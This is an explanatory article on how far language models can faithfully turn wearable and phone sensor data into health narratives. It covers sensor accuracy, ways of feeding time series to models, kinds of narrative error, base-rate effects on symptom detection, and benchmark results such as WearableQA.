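# How far language models can be trusted to describe health sensor data

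## Health sensor data and how a language model turns it into text

Health sensor data are measurements that a watch, phone, home sensor or medical monitor records over time, such as heart rate, steps or sleep. About 45% of American adults use a wearable device that collects them, according to *HybridSense-LLM*, a paper on predicting wellness from such data. Most of this recording is passive sensing, which runs automatically without the person having to answer questions. The result is a long table of numbers that few patients or doctors have time to read. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn the table into a narrative, a few paragraphs of prose describing the data, but the narrative can contain errors.

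Developers have three main uses in mind. The first is consumer coaching, which gives the wearer advice on sleep or exercise. In *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*, Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini for this, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a product in the same area. The second is preparing for a consultation. A clinician who already treats someone for depression or anxiety could first read a summary of that patient's recent state, as Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *LENS*. The third is home monitoring, where staff who look after people at a distance could read a daily report instead of piecing together plots and alert logs. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this on data from people living with dementia.

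### What the devices measure and what they calculate

A watch shines light into the skin and detects how much comes back, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Blood absorbs light, so the amount changes with every pulse, and software times the pulses to get a heart rate. The software also calculates heart rate variability (HRV) from small differences in the time between beats. An accelerometer registers movement, and software picks out the rhythm of walking to count steps. The watch has no sensor for sleep or stress. A phone adds its location, when its owner locks and unlocks it, and in some studies the minutes of speech near its microphone.

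Sleep stages and "stress" scores are further removed from what the sensor records. Sleep laboratories identify the stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A typical watch records none of these, so its software estimates the stages from movement and pulse. Vendors usually calculate stress scores with their own formulas, based largely on heart rate and heart rate variability.

*Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes low-level data, the raw signal, from high-level measures that an algorithm computes from it. The raw signal keeps fine detail but also noise and motion artefacts. Computed measures are easier to interpret but lose some of that detail. Averaging over time also loses detail. Daily or weekly values show long trends more steadily, but they weaken or hide brief events that minute-by-minute data preserve, such as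 a short episode of irregular heartbeat.

Much of the research with language models starts from heavily processed data. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models 16 daily metrics per person, including deep-sleep percentage and average stress level, for up to 500 days. A model given an average stress level of 41 receives one number in place of a day of pulse readings and cannot inspect the formula that produced it.

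Records also contain faults unrelated to the body. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes the usual ones: a phone and a watch that both count the same steps, flights across time zones, clock changes, days without data, late syncs, and a switch to a new device partway through. Any of these can produce a jump or dip that looks like a change in health.

### Asking the person

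Sensors record behaviour and physiology, but researchers and clinicians still have to ask people how they feel. A standard short questionnaire for depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. People rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, scoring each from 0 to 3. The symptoms include low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of self-harm. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD) works the same way for anxiety, with items on nervousness and uncontrollable worry. The full GAD has seven items and the shortest version has two.

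People can struggle to remember two weeks accurately, so momentary self-report, also known as ecological momentary assessment (EMA), uses short questions several times a day. Xu and colleagues followed people with major depression for 90 days and asked them 14 questions, mostly about the previous four hours, three times a day. Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("constantly"). The researchers adapted the questions from the PHQ-9 and GAD, and paired each set of answers with the preceding four hours of watch and phone data.

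Researchers can check a narrative against such answers, but the answers are not PHQ-9 scores. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, and a high rating for low mood on one afternoon is weak evidence about the whole period. A narrative that reports "low mood this afternoon" as "depression" therefore makes a different claim from the one the person's answer supports.

### Five ways to give a time series to a language model

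A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers. Developers therefore have to convert a heart-rate trace into a form the model accepts, and the conversion can lose information before the model writes anything.

The simplest method is to paste the numbers into the prompt as text. This keeps every value exact, but the prompt grows quickly. In a test on a robot's movement data, *MMTA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one typical recording took 167,041 tokens as text. *From Consistency to Complementarity* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually have trouble identifying trends and repeating patterns in numbers presented this way.

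Kodathala and colleagues placed 45-day records of ten synthetic people in the prompts of nine models and asked 100 questions with known answers. The model gpt-oss-120b added the phone's steps to the watch's and reported 11,405 for a day on which the person took 7,409. Llama 3.3 70B described a flat HRV series as "down". Mistral Small 3.1 gave a seven-day step total although three of the days had no data. Stronger models made few mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98 of the 100 questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 96, compared with 63 for Llama 3.3 70B. The questions were narrow and had one answer each, but a model that writes a narrative must also decide what to mention.

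A second method is to compute summary statistics first and give the model only those. Shukla and colleagues supplied the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal, plus flags for abnormal values. Belyaeva and colleagues trained their coaching model on daily figures. This method spares the model most of the arithmetic but loses timing and short events. If a person's heart rate is 68 beats per minute all day except for 40 minutes at 118, the 24-hour average is 69.4, which gives no sign of the episode.

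Statistics can also look more reliable than they are. A language model given only a correlation coefficient has no information about how many nights of data it is based on. MIT Media Lab's *PhysioLLM* calculates patterns and relationships in a user's Fitbit data and has a language model describe them. In its trial, 24 people contributed one week of data each. Two sleep experts who reviewed the output found the insights generally reasonable, but thought the system overemphasized correlations and asked for more cautious wording where data were sparse.

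In the third method, software plots the signal as a chart, and a model that accepts images reads it. Ni and colleagues describe charts as conveying overall shape well but exact values poorly, the reverse of text. The choice of axes also matters. Four hours of heart rate at one reading every ten seconds is 1,440 readings, so a chart 800 pixels wide must fit nearly two readings into each column of pixels. If the vertical axis covers a wide range, a rise of 15 beats per minute can look almost flat.

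Studies conflict on whether models do better with plots or with text. In *HEARTS*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that two models did worse with plots than with text on ten tasks with short signals. Shukla and colleagues got their best reporting of abnormal events from plots, but they gave the plots to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the text to much smaller open models, so the difference could be due to the models rather than the format.

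The fourth method adds a trained encoder, a small neural network that sits in front of the language model. It cuts the signal into patches of, say, 16 consecutive readings and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers like those the model uses internally for a word. Four hours of heart rate then become 90 vectors. Zhang and colleagues' encoder reduced their 167,041 tokens to 722. *MotionTeller* (Jacobson, 2025) used this approach to write daily summaries from minute-by-minute movement data, after training on 54,383 pairs of recordings and texts.

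Compressing sensor data with an encoder also loses precision. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to explain why a driver had braked, a task whose labels depend on exact speeds and accelerations, and the version that read the data as plain text scored 11% higher than the version that used an encoder. Many encoders also rescale each signal around its own average, which would make a resting heart rate of 60 look the same as one of 100. Xu and colleagues avoid this by including the original average and range in the prompt. Very few large collections of sensor data come with matching descriptions, so *SensorLM* (2025) used automatically generated ones. Training on such pairs does little to make an encoder preserve details that the descriptions never mention.

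In the fifth method, the model writes code, a computer runs it on the data, and the model receives the results without ever reading the full series. Li and colleagues tested models this way because some of their signals run to more than a million readings. Kodathala and colleagues, whose company develops the AskWearables software, use a stricter version in which a language model translates the question into one of eight fixed calculations and tested code carries it out. Pooled over all nine models, accuracy on their synthetic questions rose from 83% with the pasted record to 97% with this version.

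When software does the calculations, the arithmetic is reliable, but the model receives only the results it requests. A request such as "summarise my week" does not specify a calculation, and if no code checks for a fast pulse at rest, the summary cannot report one. Fixed calculations also leave gaps. On questions from an older public test set, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% correctly with the whole record in its prompt and 45% through AskWearables. A model can also misreport a correct result. In one run, the software returned a step total with a warning that it covered four of seven days and that the true total was unknown, but Llama 3.3 70B reported the partial sum as the answer.

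Developers can combine these methods. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes a language model that received predictions from a separate model trained on sensor data. Raters found health summaries based on these predictions more specific and safer than summaries written straight from the data.

### How a narrative can be wrong

Faithfulness is how well the measurements that the model received support every statement in a narrative. Clinical coherence is how internally consistent and medically plausible the narrative is. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone but needs the measurements to judge faithfulness.

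The following readings are fictional. They cover four hours of one person's early morning.

| Time | Heart rate, lowest to highest (beats per minute) | Steps | Minutes asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–04:30 | 55–60 | 0 | 30 |
| 04:30–05:00 | 54–59 | 0 | 30 |
| 05:00–05:30 | 94–102 | 0 | 0 |
| 05:30–06:00 | 93–101 | 0 | 0 |
| 06:00–06:30 | 62–68 | 0 | 30 |
| 06:30–07:00 | 58–63 | 0 | 30 |
| 07:00–07:30 | 70–84 | 310 | 0 |
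| 07:30–08:00 | 72–88 | 640 | 0 |

A language model might write these five sentences about them:

1. "The wearer slept for two of the four hours." This is faithful: the last column adds up to 120 minutes.
2. "After getting up at 07:00 the wearer slowed down, taking fewer steps in the second half-hour than in the first." This is a misstated trend, a claim about direction, size or timing that the measurements contradict. Steps rose from 310 to 640.
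3. "Heart rate was 54 to 68 during sleep and 70 to 88 once the wearer was walking." Both ranges are correct, but the sentence passes over the hour from 05:00 to 06:00, and no other sentence mentions it. That is an omission, a clinically relevant event that is in the data and missing from the narrative. Shukla and colleagues count a heart rate below 50 or above 90 as abnormal and mark it as sustained after 30 minutes. Here it stayed above 90 for an hour while the person took no steps.
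4. "The wearer felt anxious on waking." This is an invented finding, a symptom, event or value with no support in the data. No sensor recorded a feeling, and nobody asked.
5. "The broken sleep suggests that the wearer is under stress." The sleep was indeed broken, and stress is one possible reason. The table cannot separate it from illness, noise or a bad dream. An explanation that implies more than the evidence can justify is epistemic overreach, even if nothing in it is plainly false.

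Poor sleep, a slow morning, anxiety and stress still form a coherent narrative, and a clinician who hadn't seen the table would have little reason to doubt it. But it leaves out the hour of fast heartbeat at rest, which the clinician would probably most want to know about.

An omission can also occur before the model writes anything. If the software had passed on only the average heart rate for the four hours, about 74, the model could have reported that figure accurately and the event would still be missing. A check for omissions therefore has to compare the text with the original record, not just with the model's input.

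Even a narrative with no factual errors can leave a false impression. For *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), researchers spent three months sending daily summaries of home sensor data to an older woman and a relative who lived elsewhere. At the first check-in, she seemed to complain that the summaries were inaccurate. The researchers later found that the facts were correct, but the phrasing had given her the impression that she "did nothing" during the day.

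## What the signals can and cannot show about symptoms

A language model can introduce errors into a narrative by misreading its input. It can also make errors because the input lacks the necessary information, and a better model would not fix those. This second kind of error becomes more likely the further the narrative goes beyond what the sensor recorded.

### Three steps from sensor to symptom

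The sentence "the wearer slept badly and may be depressed" depends on three inferences. Software first converts a sensor signal into a quantity, such as a heart rate of 58 beats per minute. It then infers a behaviour from several quantities, such as seven hours of sleep from a slow pulse and a still wrist. Finally, a person or a model infers a mental or medical state, such as depression, from the behaviour. An error at one step carries into the next.

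The step from sensor to quantity is the most reliable, at least at rest. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* puts the typical error of a resting heart rate at about 2 beats per minute. Movement increases the error by an amount that varies by device. Gielen, Van Oost and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Optical Heart Rate Measurements for 10 Commercial Wearables*, compared nine watches and a ring with a chest strap while 45 healthy adults rested, did a stressful computer task and walked. The median error was 4.5 beats per minute for the Fitbit Charge 6, 5.0 for the Apple Watch SE and 14.3 for the Fitbit Inspire 3, which usually read too low. Stop-start walking made several devices less accurate, but heat and cold had no significant effect. The study tested each device in only ten sessions.

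Other tests have found the devices more accurate. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, an Apple Watch Series 8 mostly stayed within about 2 beats per minute of the reference during exercise. If a narrative describes an hour of fast pulse at rest, the underlying measurement is therefore probably sound. A difference of five beats per minute between two walks could be measurement error.

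Tracking sleep requires the second step, inferring behaviour from a measured quantity, and the errors there are larger. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 62 adults spend a night in a sleep laboratory, each wearing two to four watches. All six devices recognised more than 90% of the 30-second periods in which the person was asleep, but only 29% to 52% of those in which the person was awake. A motion sensor records much the same signal from someone lying awake and still as from someone asleep. When the watches had to distinguish wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep, their agreement with the laboratory ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

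Rings have similar trouble identifying sleep stages. The review *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* reports that the third-generation Oura ring scored about 94% for recognising sleep and 73% to 75% for recognising wakefulness, but only 53% for identifying the right stage.

The watches' errors tend to make sleep look better than it was. On average, the Garmin Vivosmart 4 recorded 4 minutes awake after the person first fell asleep, while the laboratory recorded 42. A model given the Garmin figure could faithfully summarize it as "slept soundly, with almost no interruptions." The person may have been awake for much of an hour, which a clinician treating depression would want to know.

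### Stress scores and depression detectors

Evidence for the third step, from behaviour to mental state, is weaker still. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues had students in the Netherlands wear the same model of Garmin watch for 85 days. The students rated how stressed and tired they felt four times a day, and how well they had slept each morning. The researchers compared the stress and tiredness ratings with the watch's scores for the half hour around each rating. They report each association in standard deviations, where 0 means no relationship.

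| What the student rated | What the watch reported | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery", an energy score | −0.082 |
| Stress | Stress score | 0.026 |

The sign for tiredness is negative because a tired person should have a low energy score. For stress, the link was close to zero on average, and for many students it was the opposite of what was expected. Time of day mattered far more. When the researchers left time of day out of their model, self-reported stress accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score.

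Garmin's formula may be part of the reason. More than half of all stress scores fell between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, and many were exactly 25. The researchers speculated that the company wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. The self-reports were limited too, because the study used a single question about stress and most students gave low ratings, which left little variation to detect. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so the figures may differ in patients.

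A stress score can be a fair measure of bodily arousal. But *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate alone tracked self-reported stress more closely than Garmin's score did. A model that receives "average stress: 41" and writes "you felt moderately stressed" is treating the vendor's "stress" label as evidence of how the person felt.

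*Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies in which researchers trained models to detect stress in daily life, with reported accuracies from 42% to 100%. Records from the same person may have appeared in both the training data and the test data in 13 of the 28 studies where this was possible. A model can then score well by recognising the person instead of the stress. Many of the unusually high results came from these 13 studies.

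The pooled figures for depression look much better. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies and found that detectors flagged 89% of people with depression (the sensitivity) and left 93% of people without it unflagged (the specificity).

The evidence behind these figures is narrow. Of the 16 studies in the review, 11 used one public dataset, and most of those used data from the same 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. Few researchers tested their models on a new population. The studies also compared people with depression to healthy people, and telling those groups apart is easier than distinguishing depression from the effects of grief, flu or caring for a newborn. For depressive episodes, sensitivity was 86% and specificity 65%, based on only two studies.

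Single phone measurements show only weak links with depression. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. People who travelled shorter distances tended to have higher depression scores (a correlation of −0.25), as did people who spent more time at home (0.10). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each measure has in common with depression scores, about 6% for distance and 1% for time at home. These figures may be too high, because the researchers found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* lists similarly weak correlations for individual sleep measures, from 0.12 to 0.24.

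### One signal, many causes

Weak correlations are expected when many different events produce the same reading. Heart rate rises with exercise, anxiety, pleasure, pregnancy and many illnesses. Eiko Fried, a researcher on the Dutch student study, said in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025) that "you could be afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused."

Two earlier studies suggest that a high Garmin stress score does not always mean the wearer feels stressed or unwell. Siepe and colleagues cite research in which the score stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. In a study summarised in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, the score rose with moderately and highly intense positive moods but was not associated with agitated negative ones. A narrative based on the score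 could therefore report stress when the wearer was in a good mood.

Phone data are just as ambiguous. If a phone stays at home all day, its owner may be in a low mood, but may also have a cold or a deadline, be avoiding bad weather, or have gone out without the phone.

Other sensors can rule out some explanations. If the accelerometer shows no movement, exercise is an unlikely cause of a fast pulse, and a temperature sensor could suggest fever. Anxiety, excitement and a bad dream would still be possible, and the simplest way to choose between them is to ask the person. Without that answer, a model's description that picks one of them goes beyond the evidence.

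### Symptoms that no sensor records

Some symptoms have no sensor that measures them. The table below lists the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the closest measurement a watch or phone can make for each without asking the person anything.

| Symptom | Closest passive measurement |
|---|---|
| Sleeping too little or too much | Estimated sleep time |
| Moving slowly or restlessly | Wrist movement |
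| Tiredness | Steps, vendor's energy score |
| Loss of interest | Places visited, calls made |
| Trouble concentrating | Switching between phone apps |
| Low mood | None; activity is weakly related |
| Poor appetite or overeating | None |
| Guilt or feeling like a failure | None |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | None |

Researchers have tried to predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour from passive data. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* describes short-term prediction as promising in people already at acute risk, but suicide attempts as potentially difficult to predict. Attempts are rare, and the data contain little useful signal compared with the noise.

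Sensors don't measure guilt, so a narrative written only from sensor data has no direct evidence for mentioning it. The model may have learned that people who sleep badly and stay at home often report guilt, but that pattern describes a group and doesn't show that a particular person feels guilty. Sensor data also can't show whether someone has had thoughts of self-harm. If the model writes that there were "no thoughts of self-harm", a clinician who believes it might not ask the patient about them.

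### Why most reports of an uncommon symptom can be false

When a symptom has a low base rate, meaning that it is uncommon, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a symptom is present in 8.8% of records, and that a hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. In 1,000 records:

- 88 have the symptom, and the detector flags 70% of them, or about 62.
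- 912 do not have it, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them, or about 182.
- The detector flags about 244 records in total, and 62 of those 244 are correct, which is 25%.

If a language model turned every flag into a sentence such as "the wearer has been feeling hopeless", three-quarters of those sentences would be false.

The general formula, with *p* as the base rate, is:

share of positive statements that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

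The next table applies it to the hypothetical detector and to the pooled figures from Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of positive statements that would be true.

| Base rate | Hypothetical detector (70%, 80%) | Depression detection (89%, 93%) | Episode prediction (86%, 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 2% |
| 8.8% | 25% | 55% | 19% |
| 30% | 60% | 84% | 51% |
| 50% | 78% | 93% | 71% |

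A research dataset can hide this effect. In the group of 55 people that most of the depression studies used, 42% had depression. At that rate, the pooled figures imply that 90% of positive results are true. In a population where 8.8% have depression, only 55% of positive results would be true, even if the detector worked equally well.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A program that always answered "no symptom" would be right 91% of the time, compared with about 79% for the hypothetical detector, but it would never find anyone who needed help.

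Narratives add a further problem because they usually cover several symptoms at once. Nine detectors, one for each PHQ-9 symptom, each with 80% specificity and independent errors, would flag at least one symptom in 87% of people who had none. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a longer list of symptoms still gives the model more chances to report something false.

### What training rewards

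A language model learns by predicting text. To train one on health data, developers show it a sensor record followed by a reference narrative, and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each word of that narrative. Training minimises the penalty −log *P*(narrative | data), which grows as that probability falls.

This training works well when the sensor data contain what the narrative describes. If short nights of sleep usually come with reports of tiredness, the model lowers its training penalty by learning the connection. Problems arise when the data contain little or nothing about a symptom.

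Take a symptom that appears in 8.8% of the reference narratives and has no relationship with the sensor data. The penalty is lowest when the model gives the symptom a probability of 8.8% for everyone. What it then writes depends on how the software chooses words:

- If the software always picks the likeliest wording, the model never reports the symptom. It is right about 912 people in 1,000 and misses all 88 who have the symptom.
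- If the software picks wording at random in proportion to its probability, the model reports the symptom in about 88 narratives. Only about 8 of them describe someone who has it.

Both methods produce fluent text that resembles the training examples but contains no information about the individual. Severity ratings have a similar problem. When the data contain little information about severity, the safest prediction is close to the middle of the group, so the model describes an average patient.

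Self-reports like those that Xu and colleagues collected include feelings that no sensor recorded. Training on them makes a model more likely to state feelings with confidence, because it is penalized less for doing so. If no reference narrative contains a sentence like "these data cannot show how the person felt", the model also learns to give such sentences a very low probability.

The labels can be crude. Sharma and colleagues describe a study that split a 100-point stress scale at 50, so an answer of 49 counted as low stress and 51 as high stress. A model trained on labels like these learns a sharp distinction that the people reporting their stress did not make.

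Developers can counter these incentives by adding examples of abstention to the training text, or by penalising unsupported statements in a later stage of training. General chatbots may never have trained on paired sensor data and self-reports, but they have trained on a lot of text in which poor sleep, stress and anxiety appear together, so they may make the same associations. From this argument, we can expect errors to be most common for symptoms that are weakly related to the signals, but we cannot tell how many errors a particular model will make.

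### When nobody is wearing the watch

Missing data can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose someone walks 8,000 steps every day but leaves their watch in a drawer for two days of the week. If the software records those days as zero, the daily average falls to 5,714, a drop of 29%. A language model that receives only the average could report a decline in activity and then suggest low mood, because inactivity is associated with depression.

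Gaps of this size are common. In the Dutch student study, the typical participant was missing 42% of the watch's stress scores and 46% of its sleep records, even after the researchers excluded people with very little data. Equipment can also fail under supervision. In the study by Schyvens and colleagues, staff charged and synchronised every watch, but all or part of the data was still lost from 18 of 43 nights with the Garmin and 15 of 35 with the Apple Watch.

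A gap in the data can also mean that the wearer was active. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains that Garmin's software withholds the stress score while it detects physical activity, so an hour with no score could be an hour of running. A model can't interpret the gap without the reason for it, which a table of daily averages rarely includes.

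Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding incomplete records. *HybridSense-LLM* excluded every seven-day period with a missing day. This prevents false zeros, but the results describe only people who wear their watches constantly, and many users of a public product will not do that.

Discarding gaps in the data may also discard information. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may stop wearing a device because they are withdrawing or getting worse. Its models were therefore given separate indicators of missing data. A narrative can similarly state that the watch recorded nothing on Tuesday and Wednesday, without guessing why.

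### What weak signals can still add

Sensor data can still be useful. In the base-rate example, a positive result raised the chance of the symptom from 8.8% to 25%, and a negative result lowered it to about 3.5%. After a positive result, a model that reported "the wearer feels hopeless" would usually be wrong, but it could accurately report the rise to 25%, which could be a good reason to ask the wearer.

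Sensors can also add to what people have already reported. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* tested this using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with depression above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Passive sensor data alone scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 from answers to a few survey questions the previous week, and the two together scored 0.80.

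Comparing a person's data with their own past can also help. A watch that always reads 14 beats too low will still show a rise of 10 beats, and a person who works from home every day will not look withdrawn just for staying in. *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* followed 131 outpatients with a history of depression or anxiety for 16 weeks. The patients reported more depressive symptoms when they had walked less, walked more slowly, travelled shorter distances or spent more time at home than usual for them.

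Schreynemackers and colleagues tried a harder task, predicting future daily symptoms in 11 people with recurrent depression. They compared their models with a simple guess, the person's own average from an earlier period. Models using sensor data beat that guess for 8 of the 11 people, reducing the typical error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a 20-point scale. A second type of model also beat it for 8 people, but not the same 8. The most useful measurements differed from person to person, so a rule that worked for one patient could fail for another.

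A personal model also needs a long history of data. Schreynemackers and colleagues required at least 60 days of training data and dropped 4 of their 15 participants for having too few valid days. Without that history, a model has to rely on patterns from other people. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* found that such models detected momentary feelings poorly, although the sensors carried some useful signal. There is still little evidence for personal comparisons. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies of how location and depression vary within the same person, and the results differed too much to combine.

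A narrative that respects these limits might read: "Steps were 30% below this person's usual level for two weeks, with the watch worn every day. A drop like this is somewhat more common when depressive symptoms are worse, but illness, travel or a change of routine could also explain it." Any probability in the narrative needs checking against outcomes. When narratives give a 25% chance of a symptom, the person should turn out to have it about a quarter of the time.

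## Benchmarks that test whether models read the measurements correctly

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. For health sensor data, researchers can write a program that calculates each answer from the measurements, so nobody has to judge whether a text sounds right. These tests cover one part of faithfulness, which is whether a model gets a number, trend or relationship right when asked for it.

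The most detailed results come from WearableQA, which Lee and colleagues released in September 2026. Four other projects provide further results. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) tests PHIA, a system that writes and runs its own code. The paper appeared in Nature Communications in 2026, but the figures below come from the 2024 version. *WEQA* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses among ready-made tools. HEARTS covers a wider range of medical signals, and AskWearables, from November 2026, includes results for current models.

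| Test | Authors | Data | Questions | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WearableQA | Lee and colleagues | 200 real users, up to 500 days each | 4,084 | 14 |
| PHIA | Merrill and colleagues | 4 synthetic users | 4,000 with calculated answers | Gemini Ultra 1.0 |
| HEARTS | Li and colleagues | 16 datasets, from sleep to surgery | 20,226 | 16 |
| WEQA | Zhang and colleagues | 358 people in four datasets | 1,123 | Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen3-Max |
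| AskWearables | Kodathala and colleagues | 10 synthetic people, 45 days each | 100 in the main test | 9 |

### How researchers calculate the right answers

Each WearableQA question comes with a user's daily measurements, age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity, and sometimes blood-test results. The model picks one of ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. About 2,700 questions require calculation, such as finding which two measures are most strongly correlated. The other 1,400 or so require health interpretation, such as choosing the risk description that fits the user's record.

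A program works out the answer to each question. It finds the most closely linked pair by calculating the correlation for every candidate pair, including with one measure lagging the other by up to three days, and selecting the strongest. It counts a resting heart rate as elevated if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the user's average for the previous 28 days. For someone with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, the cut-off would be 63.

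Real records are noisy, so Lee and colleagues dropped questions whose answers could easily have come out differently. For questions about a link between two measures, the correlation had to be at least 0.5 in absolute value and have the same sign in both halves of the period. The answer also had to stay the same when the researchers removed any single day, and in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the days. These filters make the answers dependable, but they remove borderline cases that a model would meet in everyday use.

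A model can also score well without reading the data, by using general knowledge or clues in the options. In an early version of WearableQA, steps and calories burned were so often the most closely linked pair that models could guess the answer. Some options appeared only alongside particular right answers. Lee and colleagues revised these questions, and three language models and then people reviewed the set. All three models were also among the 14 tested.

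To check that the final questions depended on the measurements, the researchers withheld the time series from Claude Opus 4.6 but left in the blood results, personal details and comparison figures for other users. Its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 17.3%, so most of the questions can't be answered by guesswork. Questions that depend on a user's longer history, such as those about unusual episodes, were the exception. Claude answered 75.9% of these correctly with the full record and 42.6% without the time series, so a high score on them is weaker evidence that a model has read the data.

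### Most models interpret better than they calculate

With the full record in the prompt, scores ranged from 19.6% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%.

Thirteen of the 14 models did better on health interpretation than on calculation. GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% on interpretation and 45.0% on calculation, and the older GPT-4o scored 53.5% and 25.3%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on calculation, scoring 75.4%, compared with 67.8% on interpretation. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers created the wrong options differently for the two groups of questions, and some may have been easier to rule out.

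This pattern would produce narratives that are clinically coherent but unfaithful to the data. A model that misreads a trend can still give a sensible medical explanation for the trend it incorrectly reports.

Accuracy also varied widely between types of calculation:

| Question type | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise one measure | 77.4% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
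| Count departures from the usual level | 74.8% | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| Find unusual episodes | 58.8% | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Identify the shape of a trend | 41.0% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| Find the most closely linked pair | 15.3% | 32.8% | 68.3% |
| Work out how long recovery took | 37.0% | 36.8% | 35.9% |

Trends matter most for narratives because almost every summary of a week or month describes one. GPT-5.4 got the shape of a trend wrong in 59% of these questions, and the other two models did so in more than a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the other two on recovery time, despite its large lead elsewhere.

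Models also did better when they reasoned before answering. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 dropped from 51.2% to 33.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 60.2% to 40.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than two points. A developer who removes reasoning to make a product faster could make its summaries less accurate.

### Relying on expectation instead of the data

A model can predict some relationships between measures without looking at anyone's data. Walking burns energy, so step counts and active calories rise together in almost everyone. The link between resting heart rate and stress score varies more from person to person, so a model has to find it in each person's data.

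Lee and colleagues compared accuracy on the two kinds of pair, using only pairs whose measures were strongly linked in the user's data. Models that were reading the measurements should have done about equally well on both.

| Model | Predictable pairs | Pairs that must be read from the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 66.7% |
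| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 94.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear to have relied heavily on what is usually true. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the unpredictable pairs, so not all language models have this weakness.

The samples were small, with 102 predictable pairs and 29 others. The published percentages also seem to be midpoints of confidence intervals, and such midpoints pull extreme results towards 50%. GPT-5.4's 15.0% corresponds to 3 correct answers out of 29, about what random guessing would give. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures correspond to perfect scores on both sets.

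Every pair in this comparison was strongly linked, so the errors were failures to describe a real relationship. A model that relies on expectation could also report a familiar link that is absent from the person's data, but the comparison did not test for this.

### Charts did not help, but code did

Lee and colleagues tried to raise GPT-5.4's score by changing how they presented the data. The model scored between 49.9% and 51.5% with each of four text layouts, including a spreadsheet format and a table. It did much worse with charts, scoring 36.6% with one plot per measure and 34.1% with several measures on each plot. Adding a chart to the text made almost no difference. The records cover hundreds of days, and the questions often depend on exact values, which are hard to read from a plot.

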